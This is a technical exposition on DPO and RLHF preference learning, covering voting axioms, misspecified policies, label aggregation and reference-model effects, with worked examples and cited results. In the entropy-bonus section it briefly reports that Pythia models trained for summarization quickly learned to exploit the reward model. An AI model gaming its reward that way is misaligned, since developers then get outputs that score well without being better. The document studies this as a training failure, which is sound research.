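Language models aren't log-linear over whole responses, because they normalize probabilities at every token. But Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that a smooth policy is approximately log-linear near the reference model. When the parameters change slightly, a response's log-probability changes by roughly its gradient times the parameter change, so the gradient acts as the feature vector φ(y). A large beta keeps the trained model near the reference, and the approximation error shrinks in proportion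 to 1/beta.

The failure in the six-response example depends on having more responses than the two features can handle independently. If a model has more trainable parameters than there are responses in the data, the gradients may be linearly independent. If they are, the model can give those responses any implicit rewards, and the tabular result applies again, at least to the responses in the data. A developer who trains only a small set of added parameters has less protection against the failure. No model has enough parameters to treat all possible responses independently, so the limit always applies to text outside the dataset.

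### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues start from a population that is much easier to satisfy than the one in Ge and colleagues' example. Its preference shares follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a single true reward, and the labels are unlimited. A tabular policy would recover that reward. For a restricted policy, they rewrite the DPO loss as a constant plus

sum over pairs of n(a, b) · KL(true share ‖ predicted share),

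where n(a, b) is the number of labels on the pair and KL compares the two possible outcomes of a label. DPO thus finds the reward that comes closest to the true one among those the policy can express, which amounts to a projection. If the policy can express the true reward, the sum reaches zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts determine which errors are expensive, and the same annotators with the same preferences can produce different rankings.

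Their example has three responses, the best, the middling and the worst, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, respectively. Raising the middling response's probability therefore lowers the best one's, and the worst one's always lies between the two. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 73% of people prefer the best to the middling, 73% the middling to the worst, and 88% the best to the worst.

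Suppose 50 labels compare the middling response with the worst, and only 5 cover each of the other pairs. Fitting the well-sampled pair means raising the probability of the middling response, which the policy can't do without lowering the probability of the best one.

| Training | θ | Best | Middling | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
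| DPO, counts 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 labels per pair | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

When the counts are lopsided, DPO makes the best response the least probable, and the average reward falls below the untrained model's. When the counts are equal, DPO ranks the best response first.

The reversal is serious, but it violates neither axiom. The Pareto axiom applies only to unanimous preferences, and the example has none. Ge and colleagues' version of the majority axiom doesn't apply either, because the majority ranking puts the middling response second and no value of θ can do that. With the lopsided counts, the best response beats both others by majority but finishes last, which violates Condorcet consistency. Equal counts don't correct the whole ranking, because the worst response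 still ranks above the middling one, although 73% of people prefer the middling one.

### The AuxDPO remedy

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that adds an offset to each response's implicit reward during training and discards the offsets afterwards. The offsets can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without restrictions, they would absorb the entire reward and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore limits them to reward changes that do not change the policy two-stage training would choose, at least close to the reference model.

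In the example, this rule requires the best and middling responses to have the same offset. The true rewards, listed as (middling, best, worst), are (1, 2, 0), and they split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 · (1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy can express the first part, which gives θ = −0.5 when beta is 1. The offsets absorb the second part. The two parts together fit every pair perfectly, so the counts no longer affect the result. The paper describes this result as the correct ordering, but AuxDPO also leaves the worst response above the middling one, at 0.30 against 0.19. AuxDPO changes which policy training selects, but it can't make the policy express a ranking that the policy is unable to represent.

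Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general preferences, and then gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO scored 46.6% on held-out questions and AuxDPO scored 52.0%.

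They also measured how often each model gave the better of two responses the higher probability, using pairs from RewardBench 2. After UltraFeedback training, DPO improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 14% relative to the untrained model, and AuxDPO improved it by 32%. With the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. AuxDPO beat DPO in all of these comparisons, though in one of them another variant of DPO beat both.

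These gains are large, but it isn't clear that they come from the mechanism in the theory. When a model has more parameters than there are responses and the gradients are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the restriction, so AuxDPO is the same as DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets that helped may therefore be ones the theory rules out. The experiments also have no two-stage baseline, and they use questions with correct answers rather than a population with differing views, so they don't measure how often DPO breaks either axiom.

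### Worse than which reward model?

The argument that DPO does worse compares a restricted policy with an unrestricted reward model. But explicit reward models are restricted too, and Ge and colleagues' theorem is about restricted reward models. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the log-linear derivation shows that they learn the same reward and reverse the same pairs.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work through the possible combinations in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. They score each method by the two-stage objective, computed with the true reward.

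| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the ideal model | The methods tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage training does at least as well | Either can win; they tie if both can express the same rewards |

The bottom-right case is probably the most realistic. Shi and colleagues construct examples of it in which the richer of the two wins and others in which it loses, even when it can express everything the other can and more. Extra capacity helps only if it brings the learned reward closer to the true one in ways that matter for the final policy.

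In practice the policy has often been the larger network. Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 OpenAI system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model. They argue that the policy needs the extra size because its task is harder. A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its probability for that word must already reflect how good the likely continuations are. They credit Gokul Swamy and colleagues (2025) with a similar explanation, that judging an answer can be easier than producing one.

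Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They compared two-stage training with online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the model changes. The two-stage method did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave it the true reward. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, and also when they restricted both the policy and the reward model. The experiments are small, but they show that either method can do better, depending on which models are restricted.

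Limited data is a separate reason DPO may do worse. In a task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues suppose the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. After n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model designed to fit such simple rewards is of order k·log(d)/n. DPO's error is of order d/n, because its implicit reward mixes the true reward with the reference model's behavior and so depends on many more features. This disadvantage remains even if the policy can express the true reward exactly.

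None of these comparisons tests Pareto directly, but the six-response example can. In that example, an unrestricted reward model ranks c' above c by about 0.78, as the unanimous preference requires. The two-stage method then trains a log-linear policy on that reward. When beta is large, Gopalan and colleagues' formula for the two-stage optimum reduces to a least-squares fit of the reward to the features, with each response weighted by its reference probability. If the reference model gives all six responses equal probability, the result is w ≈ (0.54, 0.11), and c' again ends up about 0.05 below c on the implicit-reward scale.

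The flexible reward model therefore satisfies Pareto, but the language model trained on it doesn't, and the reversal is nearly as large as under DPO. The second view is right that DPO's implicit reward can violate a unanimous preference that a flexible reward model would respect. But the final policy may still violate that preference under two-stage training, because the same restricted network has to learn from the reward in either case. Two-stage training has a more dependable advantage in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where a good reward model protects the policy from lopsided counts.

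### Restoring the axioms in linear models

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that builds the ranking from the top down instead of minimizing a loss. For each position, it takes the responses that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of other responses it beats by majority. The rule satisfies both axioms if some linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. But it requires the majority preference for every pair of responses, which ordinary preference datasets rarely contain.

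*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that using a bigger model doesn't completely fix the problem. Rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features still fail both axioms. Small neural networks, with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and bounded parameters, still fail Pareto. The paper conjectures that the same holds for transformers of a fixed size. However, the counterexamples get larger as the model does. The one for polynomials of degree 10 takes 112 responses. The results rule out a guarantee for every dataset, but they don't imply that a large model will often reverse unanimous preferences on real datasets.

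*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* also proves that linear rewards satisfy Pareto under the same loss if the data meet certain conditions. Each comparison has a direction in feature space, from one response to the other, and a length. The guarantee holds, even for pairs that nobody compared, if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters have different weights. A voter's total loss then depends only on the length of w and its angle to the voter's own weights, and it falls as the angle narrows. If w contradicted a unanimous preference, tilting it toward that preference without changing its length would narrow its angle to every voter's weights. This would lower the loss, so the original w couldn't have been the minimum. The derivation for log-linear policies extends the guarantee to log-linear DPO.

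Real comparisons don't come close to covering directions uniformly, but developers can equalize the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its own length. In the six-response example, this changes the fitted weights to about (0.39, 1.27), which puts c' slightly above c and restores the whole majority ranking. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, since the directions in the example are far from uniform. The paper also proves that the Bradley–Terry loss can violate Pareto when lengths vary, even if directions are uniform.

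Pairwise majority consistency fails even with ideal data, though the paper questions whether this is a loss. If two groups hold different linear preferences, the axiom requires the reward to match the larger group's preferences exactly, so the reward must jump from one group's weights to the other's as the split crosses 50%. A developer may well prefer a gradual compromise. The Pareto axiom is harder to give up, especially when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than many people. A few principles will often favor the same response in a pair, and a Pareto violation then means that a response that is both less helpful and more harmful gets the higher reward.

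*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* leaves the data unchanged and replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are linear. As in AuxDPO, each response gets its own correction during training. The corrected rewards must respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference, except for some majority preferences that the method drops to break cycles. The program keeps the corrections small and penalizes the linear part of the reward for each comparison it gets wrong without them. Developers discard the corrections after training, because a new response wouldn't have one.

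The paper tests this on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions (2,000 statements), with 768 features per statement.

| Share of pairs that the linear reward reverses | Bradley–Terry loss | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
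| All pairs | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The overall reduction of 16.12% that the paper reports is in percentage points; the program removes about 92% of the violations. The test counts reversals on the same rankings that the methods were fitted to, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would extend to new statements. The paper also doesn't include an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit for comparison, so some of the 22.71% may come from the Borda ranking itself, which departs from the majority even when rewards can take any value.

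The unanimous pairs are easier to interpret, because an unrestricted fit to complete rankings would reverse none of them. On this dataset the linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed about one in 45, and a log-linear DPO policy with the same features and optimum would reverse the same pairs. The rate is low and the groups had only five people each, but these reversals indicate that the Pareto failure also occurs outside examples built to produce it.

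## The view that one label per pair removes the majority failure

The majority failure in the three-response example depends on split preferences, such as the 40% of people who prefer c to a. Xiao and colleagues argue that training data rarely record such splits because developers usually pay for only one label per pair, which makes the observed share either 0 or 1. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit respects majorities on such data, and they suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many voting axioms.

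### From preference shares to counts of wins

The theorem assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. With one label per pair, a response's Borda sum is the number of comparisons it won, so the fit ranks responses by wins.

If the labels agree with some ranking of n responses, the top response has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on, so sorting by wins returns that ranking. If one response wins all its comparisons, every other response loses at least once, so the winner ranks first even when the rest form a cycle. The fit therefore satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency with respect to the labels.

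The proof by Xiao and colleagues sets the slope of the loss to zero. This works only if some finite rewards minimize the loss, and none do when the labels form a ranking. An argument that Ge and colleagues use for a related loss covers this case. Rewards that follow the ranking bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero as the differences between them grow. Rewards that reverse or tie any pair have a loss of at least −log 0.5, or 0.693, on that pair alone. Any rewards with a total loss below 0.693 must therefore follow the whole ranking. Similar reasoning shows that minimizing the loss ranks a response first if it won all its comparisons. Raising its reward brings the loss on its own pairs toward zero and leaves the other pairs unchanged, but if a rival's reward is equal or higher, the loss on their pair is at least 0.693.

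Because the two losses are equivalent, this also holds for DPO with a tabular policy. Once the total loss on a prompt's labels falls below 0.693, the implicit rewards agree with every label. This condition is hard to meet when a prompt has many pairs. With 36 pairs, the average loss must fall below about 0.019. *RA-DPO* (2026), which trained language models to detect sexist text, reports a training loss of 0.563 for standard DPO, not far below the starting value of 0.693.

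### Majority-voted labels

When several annotators label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their labels with one label for the majority's choice. The loss becomes

the sum of −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) over all pairs, where more than half of the annotators prefer w to l.

A response now wins a comparison if a majority prefers it, so its number of wins is its Copeland score. If every annotator has a complete, consistent ranking and no pair is tied, this version satisfies Pareto, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. Pareto holds, much as it does under Borda scores, because a response that everyone prefers to b beats b and every response that b beats.

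In the three-response example, majority voting produces the labels a over b, a over c and b over c. These labels give scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the fit returns the majority ranking a≻b≻c. The altered example, in which the other 40% rank b≻c≻a, produces the same three labels, so a comes first there too. Tabular DPO trained on these labels would learn the same rankings.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out that this result assumes an unrestricted reward. For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy Pareto. Their example has nine responses with four features each. Eight have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The ninth, m, has 0.2 for every feature and beats all the others by majority.

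A linear reward can never rank m first. It gives m one fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses gets a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so some response x always ranks above m. For each possible x, the paper constructs a group of five voters who all prefer m to x but whose majority preferences are the same as before. A rule that uses only majorities must rank the responses the same way for all these groups, so it reverses a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

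Log-linear DPO trained on majority-voted labels is a rule of this kind, since it learns the same reward as the linear model. It does return the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it, by the same argument about the 0.693 threshold. Majority voting therefore removes the majority failure for these models but not the Pareto failure.

### How developers collect labels

Some evidence suggests that single labels are the norm. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, randomly kept one of MultiPref's four labels for each pair to imitate typical RLHF data. It also discarded ties, which made up about 26% of the labels. The single-label theorem assumes there are no ties. Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM, another preference dataset, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same response.

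According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments deliberately reduce preference shares to majority labels and treat the lost information as noise. A developer can also get shares near 0 or 1 by discarding contested pairs. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores generated images, 9 to 19 people judged each pair in the main dataset, and of these pairs, training used only those where confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. That filter would keep only the comparison of a with b in the three-response example, so the training data would contain nothing about c.

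Some recent datasets don't exactly follow either practice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with 40,476 human-annotated samples, records how strongly annotators prefer a response, from "slightly better" to "much better", but standard DPO doesn't use this information. *TaP* (2025) uses language models as annotators. They agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 sampled pairs, while three human annotators agreed on nearly 80%. Labels from a single model may be very consistent, but they reflect that model's judgment rather than the majority view of several annotators.

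The number of pairs per prompt also matters. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts, about two per prompt, but comparing three responses with each other takes three pairs. If a prompt has one pair, the theorem implies only that the response labeled as preferred gets the higher reward.

### A majority of labels and a majority of people

The theorem is about the labels in the dataset, and it doesn't imply that they agree with the majority of the population the annotators came from.

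Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's ranking procedure because ranking four to nine responses produces enough comparisons for cycles to be possible, and they say they know of no requirement that a labeler give a strict ranking. But if one labeler strictly ranks nine responses, all 36 comparisons follow that ranking, so no cycle can occur and the fit returns that person's ranking. In the three-response example, there is a 40% chance that this person belongs to the minority, in which case DPO learns c≻a≻b. Unanimous preferences survive because every labeler shares them.

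Now suppose that each of the three pairs gets one label, from an annotator chosen independently for that pair. The label on (a, b) always favors a. The labels on (a, c) and (b, c) each go against c with probability 0.6.

| Winner of a against c | Winner of b against c | Probability | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 0.36 | a≻b≻c |
| a | c | 0.24 | a≻c≻b |
| c | b | 0.24 | three-way tie (cycle) |
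| c | c | 0.16 | c≻a≻b |

With one label per pair, the fit returns the population's majority ranking only 36% of the time and puts the Condorcet winner a first only 60% of the time. With unlimited labels, the fit always returns a≻c≻b, which puts a first but isn't the majority ranking.

Cycles become much more common as the number of responses grows. If opinion is evenly split on every pair of nine responses and a different person labels each pair, the chance that the 36 labels form a consistent ranking is about 1 in 190,000. The chance that some response wins all eight of its comparisons is 3.5%, so the conditions for both guarantees are rarely met.

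Single labels can also violate Pareto, even though a tabular fit to the full preference shares never does. When the three labels form a cycle, all rewards are equal, so a ties with b although everyone prefers a. Xiao and colleagues use a cycle to prove that their single-label setting fails Pareto, but they consider this limitation minor, partly because no method can satisfy the axiom when individual labelers may have cyclic preferences. That reason doesn't apply here, because everyone has a consistent ranking and the cycle comes from combining different people's labels.

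With a fourth response, DPO can reverse the unanimous preference for a over b. Suppose 60% of people rank a≻b≻c≻d and 40% rank c≻d≻a≻b, again with an independent annotator for each pair. The probability that a loses to both c and d while b beats both is 0.4² × 0.6², or about 5.8%. In that case b has two wins and a has one, so DPO gives b the higher implicit reward. The two tie another 25% of the time. If seven responses replace c and d, the chance of a reversal rises to about 21%.

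Majority voting reduces these errors, but slowly. In the three-response example, three independent labels per pair recover the majority ranking 42% of the time, and five recover it 47% of the time. Reaching 95% takes roughly 90 labels per pair. Four labels, as in MultiPref, split evenly on a 60–40 question 35% of the time, and the developer then has to choose a winner by some other rule.

Jha shows how much that choice can matter. MultiPref has two expert and two crowdworker labels for each pair, and the two experts disagreed on half of the pairs. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, the expert and crowd majorities chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all pairs. Even on the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, so a majority label also depends on whom the developer hired.

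### Single labels on similar prompts

In the table above, the average number of wins is 1.6 for a, 0.8 for c and 0.6 for b. These equal the full population's Borda sums, because the chance of winning a single label equals the preference share.

This matters because language models learn from many prompts at once. Suppose a thousand prompts raise the same conflict, and the model scores each kind of answer the same way on all of them. The thousand single labels on b against c then act like a thousand labels on one pair. About 60% of them favor b, and the fit again puts c above b. The single-label guarantee holds for a model that treats every prompt separately, but such a model would learn nothing it could use on a new prompt. Training gets closer to the case with many labels per pair as the model generalizes more.

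Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how a model's internal representation affects this kind of averaging. If the representation can't distinguish two responses, they get the same reward, and the model in effect averages their labels. A finer representation loses less information but exposes more preference cycles that no reward can fit. They prove that the loss above the best achievable level splits exactly into two parts, one from each problem, and they extend the analysis to DPO. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, this excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Finer representations therefore bring a model closer to the conditions of the single-label theorem but don't reliably improve the fit.

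An experiment in *RA-DPO* suggests that averaging happens in practice. Relabeling every pair with the vote of one randomly drawn annotator changed 17% of the labels in a random sample of the data, but accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points for a Llama model and 0.4 for a Qwen model. One would expect a larger drop if the models had simply memorized each label. The result suggests that single labels do little harm to accuracy, but it also weakens the case that they protect DPO from the majority failure, since a model that averages out individual votes is responding to preference shares. However, the task was sexism detection, where accuracy has a clear meaning, rather than a choice between answers that different people like for different reasons.

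### What majority voting discards

A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people prefer the winning response. In the three-response example, the labels are identical to those from a population in which everyone ranks a≻b≻c, so a model trained on them can't reflect the 40% who like c best.

Xiao and colleagues raise this concern later in the same paper. If three voters prefer one response and two prefer another, they argue, a model that always gives the first ignores the minority, and it would be fairer to give the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. They turn this into an axiom called preference matching, which applies when the Bradley–Terry model describes the population exactly. Fitting rewards to the full preference shares satisfies the axiom if each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Majority voting violates the axiom because it turns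 a 60% share into 100% before the fit.

Their strongest axiom, group preference matching, covers populations that no single Bradley–Terry reward can describe. It requires averaging the response distributions of different groups of annotators. When each person has a strict ranking, this gives each response a probability close to the fraction of people who rank it first. In the three-response example, that means about 60% for a, 40% for c and almost nothing for b. This places c above b, which matches the Borda ranking but not the majority ranking. Accepting this axiom therefore means giving up pairwise majority consistency in this example, and with it the main reason for relabeling by majority vote.

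*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the fraction of annotators who chose each label. Halpern and colleagues describe training a small set of reward models whose combined choices match those fractions. Each reward model produces its own policy, and a developer can preserve the disagreement by drawing answers from the mixture of policies. Standard DPO trains only one policy, so it has to resolve the disagreement during training, either by adding up the fractions or by counting majorities.

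## Whether to judge the implicit reward or the model's own probabilities

The proofs about DPO and the two axioms rank responses by implicit reward, which measures how much training raised each response's probability relative to the reference model. But users see only responses sampled from the trained model's own probabilities. Training can raise one response's probability by a larger factor than another's and still leave it less likely. DPO can therefore respect a unanimous preference in one ranking and reverse it in the other.

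### When the two orders disagree

Subtracting b's implicit reward, beta · log(π(b)/π_ref(b)), from a's and rearranging gives

log(π(a)/π(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/beta − log(π_ref(b)/π_ref(a)).

The model gives a more probability than b when the left side is positive, so

π(a) > π(b) exactly when r(a) − r(b) > beta · log(π_ref(b)/π_ref(a)).

The right side measures how much the reference model favors b over a, in units of reward. If the reference model makes the two responses equally likely, the right side is zero, and the implicit reward and the model's probabilities rank the responses in the same order. If the reference model favors a, the right side is negative, and a can remain more probable than b even with a lower reward. The condition follows from the definition of the implicit reward alone, so it holds throughout training, not just at the optimum.

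In the three-response example (60% a≻b≻c, 40% c≻a≻b), suppose beta is 1 and the reference model writes b most of the time.

| Response | Fitted reward | Reference probability | Trained probability | Trained ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.55 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 3.51 |
| c | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| b | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Everyone prefers a to b, and training moved the probabilities in the right direction, multiplying a's by 3.5 and cutting b's by a quarter. But b started with a log-probability lead of log 10, or 2.30, and a's reward lead is only 1.55, so the trained model still writes b about twice as often as a. A developer who served only the most probable response would always serve b.

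The majority ranking is a≻b≻c. The reward order, a≻c≻b, swaps b and c, and the probability order, b≻a≻c, swaps a and b. The probabilities put b above c, as 60% of people prefer, only because b started out almost seven times as likely as c.

The same thing happens in two-stage training, which has the same optimum as DPO. The reversal comes from the KL penalty. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning would settle on a, the response with the highest reward.

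Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove a version of this for a single pair under either method. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and a share p of people prefer w to l, the optimal policy satisfies

π(w)/π(l) = (π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/beta).

With beta at 1 and a reference model that favors l by 10 to 1, w becomes the more probable response only if more than 10/11 of people (about 91%) prefer it. In the three-response example, everyone prefers a to b, but the fitted rewards imply that only 82% do.

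### Ranking accuracy in trained models

Chen and colleagues also measured the ranking accuracy of real models, which is the fraction of labeled pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy, the figure benchmarks usually report for DPO models, is instead based on the order of the implicit rewards.

Length complicates the measurement because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer responses therefore tend to have lower probabilities, but annotators usually prefer them. For this reason, the researchers also computed a version that uses the average log-probability per token.

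The main comparison covered four tuned models from 2023 and early 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters. It used AlpacaFarm's validation set, whose four votes per pair made it possible to estimate preference shares and calculate what a perfectly optimized model would score.

| Model | Accuracy, whole response | Idealized | Accuracy, per token | Idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
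| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The idealized figures are medians over five values of beta, and the gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Per token, the models did barely better than chance.

The gaps probably overstate how badly training failed. The idealized score assumes that the model trained on these pairs and could adjust each one separately, so part of the gap may reflect a failure to generalize. Four votes also give only a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer each option. The calculation treats four matching votes as near-unanimity, but when 80% of people prefer the favorite, all four votes go to it 41% of the time.

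A second experiment avoids the problem of generalization by looking at the training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked in the wrong order had flipped by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss kept falling mainly because the model widened its margin on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

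They explain this with a theorem about the loss. Let c be log(π_ref(l)/π_ref(w)), the rejected response's head start before multiplying by beta. The model has the pair in the right order exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(beta · c).

This restates the earlier condition, since the loss on a pair is −log σ of the reward gap. For a and b in the worked case, the loss at the optimum is 0.193, which is above the threshold of 0.095. The threshold can be far lower for real pairs. In one training example, a user thanks the assistant for advice about VPN services. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Here c is 457.6, so with beta at 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10^(−20) before the long reply became more probable.

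That example also suggests why low ranking accuracy is hard to interpret as a failure to learn. If "You're welcome." had a probability of 1%, a particular 200-token reply could be more probable only if the model gave each of its tokens a probability of about 98% on average, which would mean reproducing the reply nearly word for word. Chen and colleagues themselves don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

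### Removing the reference model

Later work tried to close the gap by changing what DPO compares the trained model with. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found the same mismatch in the UltraFeedback training data. Almost half of the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly were ranked incorrectly by average log-probability per token. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and uses that average, multiplied by a constant, as the reward. It also requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a set margin. Starting from the Llama 3 8B base model, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 22.0% against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 18.2% for DPO.

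SimPO's reward ranks responses by their average log-probability per token, but sampling depends on the probability of the whole response. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and another has 20 tokens with an average of −0.9. SimPO gives the second a higher reward, although the model is about 3,000 times as likely to write the first. So even SimPO doesn't guarantee that preferred responses are more probable when lengths differ.

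Using the total log-probability as the reward would give that guarantee, but it works badly. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model wrote long, repetitive text. With Mistral 7B, its win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. DPO avoids some of this because it divides the trained model's probability for a response by the reference model's. A long response has a low probability under both models, so the division cancels much of the effect of length.

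A more principled way to drop the reference model is to replace the penalty for distance from it with a reward for entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more widely. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the optimal policy, which makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r(y)/alpha), where alpha is the weight on entropy. This is the DPO solution with a reference model that makes every possible response equally likely, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by probability.

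Without the reference model, the results about implicit rewards also apply to the model's probabilities. Removing it therefore fixes the Pareto failure in the output but not the majority failure. In the three-response example, the model ranks a above b, as everyone prefers, but still ranks c above b, although the majority prefers b.

Training with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty is also less stable. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. At the learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, all three quickly learned to exploit the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at much lower rates and never improved on its starting point. These were single runs, so the differences between sizes may be due to chance. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids the problem because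 its fixed dataset and target margin partly serve the same purpose as a reference model.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same entropy term for a different reason in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They object that the reference model passes its biases to the trained model even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With the entropy term at the right weight, the trained model's probabilities match those the reward model implies. On Llama 2 7B, the divergence between the two fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57. To make the method work on real text, though, they had to restrict it to responses that resemble natural language. It therefore still depends on a judgment about what counts as fluent text, but that judgment no longer ranks one fluent answer above another.

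### Correcting or refreshing the reference model

Other methods keep the reference model and limit the harm it does. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem premature satisfaction. Suppose beta is 1, the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is 3 below that for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the deficit to 1. The model still ranks the pair in the wrong order, but DPO shrinks the pair's weight to 0.12 because the model has improved by 2 relative to the reference. Without the reference model, the weight would be 0.73.

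Using a better reference model helps only a little. Yuan and colleagues found that a reference model already trained with SimPO still favored the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Their fix, HyPO, ignores the reference model on those pairs and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In a run with identical settings, the share of evaluation pairs with probabilities in the right order rose modestly, from 55.9% under DPO to 60.4% under HyPO.

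HyPO applies its rule to each label separately. When people disagree about a pair and the reference model favors b, HyPO ignores the reference model for labels that rank a over b but still uses it for labels that rank b over a. For a single pair, with beta at 1 and a reference model that makes b ten times as likely as a, setting the slope of the HyPO loss to zero shows that a becomes the more probable response once about 65% of people prefer it. That threshold was 91% under DPO, and it would be 50% with no reference model.

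Minimizing the HyPO loss on the worked case gives probabilities of about 0.65 for a, 0.21 for b and 0.14 for c. This is the majority ranking, and it preserves the unanimous preference. But the order of b and c depends heavily on how often the reference model writes b. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, HyPO is identical to DPO, and c again ranks above b. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that HyPO can amplify errors when a label is wrong and the reference model ranked the pair correctly.

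A third approach updates the reference model during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, do this to stop DPO from moving probability toward text unlike anything in the dataset. They either blend the trained model into the reference at every step or replace the reference with it at fixed intervals. Their version beat standard DPO by 9.5 points in win rate with Llama 3 8B. In a later comparison by Yuan and colleagues, it also did slightly better than SimPO when both started from the base version of that model, with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 31.8% against SimPO's 30.7%.

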